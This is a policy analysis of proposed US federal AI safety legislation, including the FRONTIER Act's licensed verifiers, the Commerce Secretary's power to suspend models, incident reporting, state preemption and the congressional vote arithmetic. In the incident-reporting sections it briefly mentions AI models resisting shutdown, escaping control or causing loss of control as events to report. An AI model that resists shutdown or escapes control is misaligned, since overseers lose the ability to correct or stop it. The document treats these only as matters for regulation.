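Fathom's main argument for private verifiers is that any testing method Congress wrote into a statute would soon be out of date. Competing verifiers could improve their methods as models changed, and the government would only have to judge the verifiers, which would help an office as small as CAISI. But the developer chooses its verifier, so a lenient one may attract more clients. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

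A verifier that made a careless assessment would face almost no consequence except losing its licence. Fathom describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes", yet the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. The immunity has a practical purpose, since few small firms could insure themselves against a billion dollars of damage, but it would leave people harmed by a careless assessment with no claim against the firm that made it.

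A reluctant administration could also delay the whole scheme, because the bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for issuing the first licence. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients.

### Letting the government intervene itself

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would instead require the Energy Department to start testing advanced models within 90 days of enactment. The tests would cover dangers such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries, and some would use classified methods. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience handling secrets, which CAISI lacks. But the government would do most of the work that the FRONTIER Act leaves to private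 firms, and it would need to find experts to do it.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, but only if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to describe in the order any correction that could remove the danger, and lift the order once the company met its conditions.

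Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 June. The company could ask for a hearing by 11 June, and the Secretary would have to decide by 11 July. The provisional order would lapse on 16 July unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. No court could review the provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose its best model for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. By comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June.

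The suspension would also cover later versions of the model and, normally, new models trained largely on its output. This would close the distillation gap for suspended models. In July, OpenAI overlooked one version of its prototype when it shut the others down, which shows why the rule would be useful.

How often a Secretary could use the power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers any model that creates such a risk today, even if no disaster is near. Fathom evidently reads the clause more narrowly, and so would most developers. If a court accepted the literal reading, the Secretary would have close to a general power to stop dangerous models.

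The sponsors tried to protect companies from improvised measures like the one against Fable 5. Under the bill, no other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have helped Anthropic in June, however, because officials feared that foreign military intelligence would obtain its models. The Commerce Department could have argued that this was a different ground, which export law still covered.

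Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which it confirmed in October after Politico reported that the company was showing it to legislators. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model but could not halt one itself, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and all other agencies would lose the power to suspend models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits after the events of June, but they are also a reasonable protection against an official with a grudge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

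### Incident reports and fines

The FRONTIER Act would require reports on far more incidents than the state laws do, because stolen weights and loss of control would count even if no one was hurt. If a nerve-agent model were stolen, its developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the theft had happened. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the visa applications would probably count if the model was above the computation threshold.

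Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a bill that deals only with incident reporting. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover based on their capabilities. Developers would have seven days to report events such as a model resisting shutdown, and the department would have to notify leaders in Congress of the most serious ones within 48 hours. This deadline is longer than the FRONTIER Act's, but Moran's bill could cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking.

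The FRONTIER Act would also increase fines by counting each day of a violation separately, at up to $1 million a day. That is a large increase over a single capped fine, but still less than the roughly $1.4 million a day that a company with $50 billion in revenue could gain from an early release. Defying a suspension would carry a fine of $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if done wilfully, which would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

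State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law. But if the federal Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would be paused. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and pursue it slowly.

### Would any of these bills require a real test?

The FRONTIER Act includes some version of all four parts of a mandatory test: a duty to test, an outside standard, disclosure, and a power to stop the release. However, these parts do not work together as a single test.

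The example of the company with the nerve-agent model shows where the connection is missing. Suppose the company counts as very large, and its verifier concludes on 20 April that the safeguards are no longer adequate. The verifier must tell the company and the Under Secretary by 27 April. The company would reply by 4 May, and the verifier would give its opinion by 11 May. Officials would know about the danger weeks before the release on 1 June, which is a great improvement on the state laws.

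If the verifier thought the danger was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Otherwise the company could release the model on 1 June without making the corrections, unless the Secretary relied on the literal reading of "imminent" or the company's own framework forbade the release. A company that was large but not very large would have no verifier. The Secretary might first learn of the nerve-agent results from the public report on release day.

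Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does better on the first three parts, because a federal office would choose the tests, run them and see the results. It is weaker on the fourth. According to Biometric Update, a developer would have to comply with the programme before releasing a model, but complying apparently means taking part in the tests, not passing them. The Energy Department would then draw up a plan for permanent oversight, and Congress could decide later what should happen to a model that did badly.

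None of the proposals would work like drug approval. The June draft indirectly required testing and also required outside audits, but it is not reported to have included a power to stop a release. Trahan's November summary adds duties on reporting and audits, but no provision announced so far would block a release because of a failed test. Moran's bill requires no tests. Anthropic's draft would require them directly, though the government would again need to show an imminent danger before a judge could act.

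### Objections to the bills

The most persistent objection to the House bills concerns state law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised the June draft's three-year bar on state laws about model development. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the bar a "generational mistake" that would turn existing minimum standards into a maximum. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the clause in court to challenge many other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

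Trahan's office replied that rules on transparency and audits should be federal, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, argued that fifty different state laws would make the United States fall behind China.

The sponsors also made some concessions. The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reports. The June draft would have blocked California's law on training data, AB 2013, but the law would probably survive under the July text because the disclosures it requires have little to do with catastrophes.

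The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, along with the New York and Illinois laws, as a target of the clause. A state lawyer could argue that duties already in force are not "new". A court would probably give more weight to the sponsors' intent, but the sponsors could easily have removed the doubt by deleting "new".

The July bill would take fewer powers from states than the June draft, but its bar has no end date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a conference on 1 December that three years was "a lifetime in AI". He was criticising a time limit that the FRONTIER Act no longer contains.

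Safety groups found the July bill better than the June draft. Nat Purser of the evaluation institute AVERI called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. The main complaint was that the sponsors had dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers across the AI industry, which ARI criticised in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* found the omission odd, because an employee, like any member of the public, could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel but could then be fired for it. The channel covers only critical safety incidents, so an employee could not use it to report a skipped test. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since a ban on retaliation is not one of the three areas the bill closes to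 states.

Industry groups mainly want one set of rules for the whole country. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft. Trahan published praise for the July bill from nine organisations, but not from another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, so Congress can learn very little from it about the cost of the three that govern frontier models.

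Trahan's November revision meets the critics' demand on state law by overriding only state rules that are less protective. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline, but not a stricter one that another state might choose. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center had argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, its deadline would be stricter than the bill's, but its definition of an incident would be weaker. A court that compared the laws clause by clause might keep the state's deadline, while one that compared them as a whole might strike down both the deadline and the definition.

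The revision also gives the industry much less reason to support the bill, because developers would face federal duties and could still face stricter ones in any state. Some companies may accept this to get predictable federal rules. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing, and Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". But Anthropic's own draft bill would override some state laws, including parts of California's, so it supports full state authority only until Congress passes a law it considers strong enough.

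### The votes

Democrats won at least 259 House seats on 3 November 2026 and Republicans won 173, with three undecided on 1 December. If Democrats stay united, they can pass any bill in the House. In the Senate they will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44.

In the Senate, opponents can delay most bills indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats are four votes short. Hawley, who helped write the strictest testing bill, is an obvious candidate. Finding three more looks feasible. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2026, 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 77% of Democrats. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll doesn't show what they wanted Congress to do, since many people who are angry about a data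 centre have no opinion on safety audits.

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats are 31 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate, so they would need about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators to vote against a President of their own party. If Democrats won all three undecided House seats, they would be 28 short in that chamber.

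This arithmetic holds only if every Democrat votes for the bill, which is far from certain. In June, the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the first draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Broadband Breakfast noted that Trahan's work with Obernolte put her at odds with party leaders who were preparing their own AI agenda. Weakening the limits on state law should win back many of these Democrats, but it may lose Obernolte and other Republicans whose support the bill would need to pass the Senate and be signed by the President.

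Congress has two ways around the filibuster or the veto, and neither is easy. A budget bill needs only 51 votes in the Senate, but any senator can object to provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, as it is for most safety rules. Congress could also attach the bill to the annual defence bill, as both parties were trying to do in November with limits on chip exports. Trump could still veto the defence bill, as he did in December 2020, partly over the legal liability of social media companies, but Congress overrode that veto.

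### The President and the committees

President Trump has called the many demands to slow down AI "negative forces". In his March 2026 framework, he asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In February, his staff wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that they were "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's safety bill, which would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote and then died in the Senate. Republican legislators can evidently be persuaded to drop such a bill, at least when a President of their own party objects.

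Fiefia then defeated a sitting Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Many issues affect a primary, but his clash with the White House didn't keep him from winning.

The President has not opposed every federal rule on AI, and he badly wants Congress to limit the states. The obvious bargain is a federal safety law in exchange for limits on state rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered him such limits in three areas. Trahan's revision offers much less, so it is easier to pass in a Democratic House and harder to get signed. The White House might accept more regulation after its task force reports, around February 2027, or after an incident worse than the Hugging Face break-in.

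Before any bill reaches the President, Democrats have to decide which committee will write it. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against such a panel to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Energy and Commerce, which now has the FRONTIER Act, could lose the most. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on the joint committee.

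A special House panel could save a broad AI bill from going through eight committees. But such panels often only investigate and recommend, while the regular committees still write the laws. If this one couldn't send bills to the floor, it would add another set of hearings to a process that Obernolte already called "frustratingly slow".

More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Beyer and Moran lead with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The caucus is informal and cannot approve bills, but its members plan to help write AI legislation and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Its leaders come from both parties and two of them already have proposals, so it may be the best place to gather votes for a compromise.

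### What could pass

Mandatory incident reporting has the best chance of passing. Moran, a Republican, proposed it, Trahan wants more of it, and Jay Clayton of the President's task force has said it was under consideration. The Alliance for Secure AI, which opposed the June draft's limits on state law, supports Moran's bill. Reporting would also be a small burden for careful developers and wouldn't let anyone delay a product. A law that gave CAISI a permanent basis and more money would be almost as easy to defend, since it would impose no duties on companies.

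Outside audits are less likely but still possible. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told the audience at Saxena's conference that both the large developers and the safety groups support them. The signatories of the White House Accord have already promised to hire auditors. They would object mainly to the cost of different audits in different states. A federal ceiling could prevent that cost, but Trahan's floor would not.

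A full mandatory test that lets the federal government refuse a model's release is unlikely to become law before January 2029 unless the President changes his mind. Even the House's strongest bill lets the government act only against an imminent catastrophe, and a Senate version will probably go no further because it needs at least four Republican votes. A narrower power to halt a model is more likely to become law, because the FRONTIER Act's original Republican sponsors and Anthropic have both accepted one. They have yet to agree whether the Commerce Secretary or a judge should give the order.
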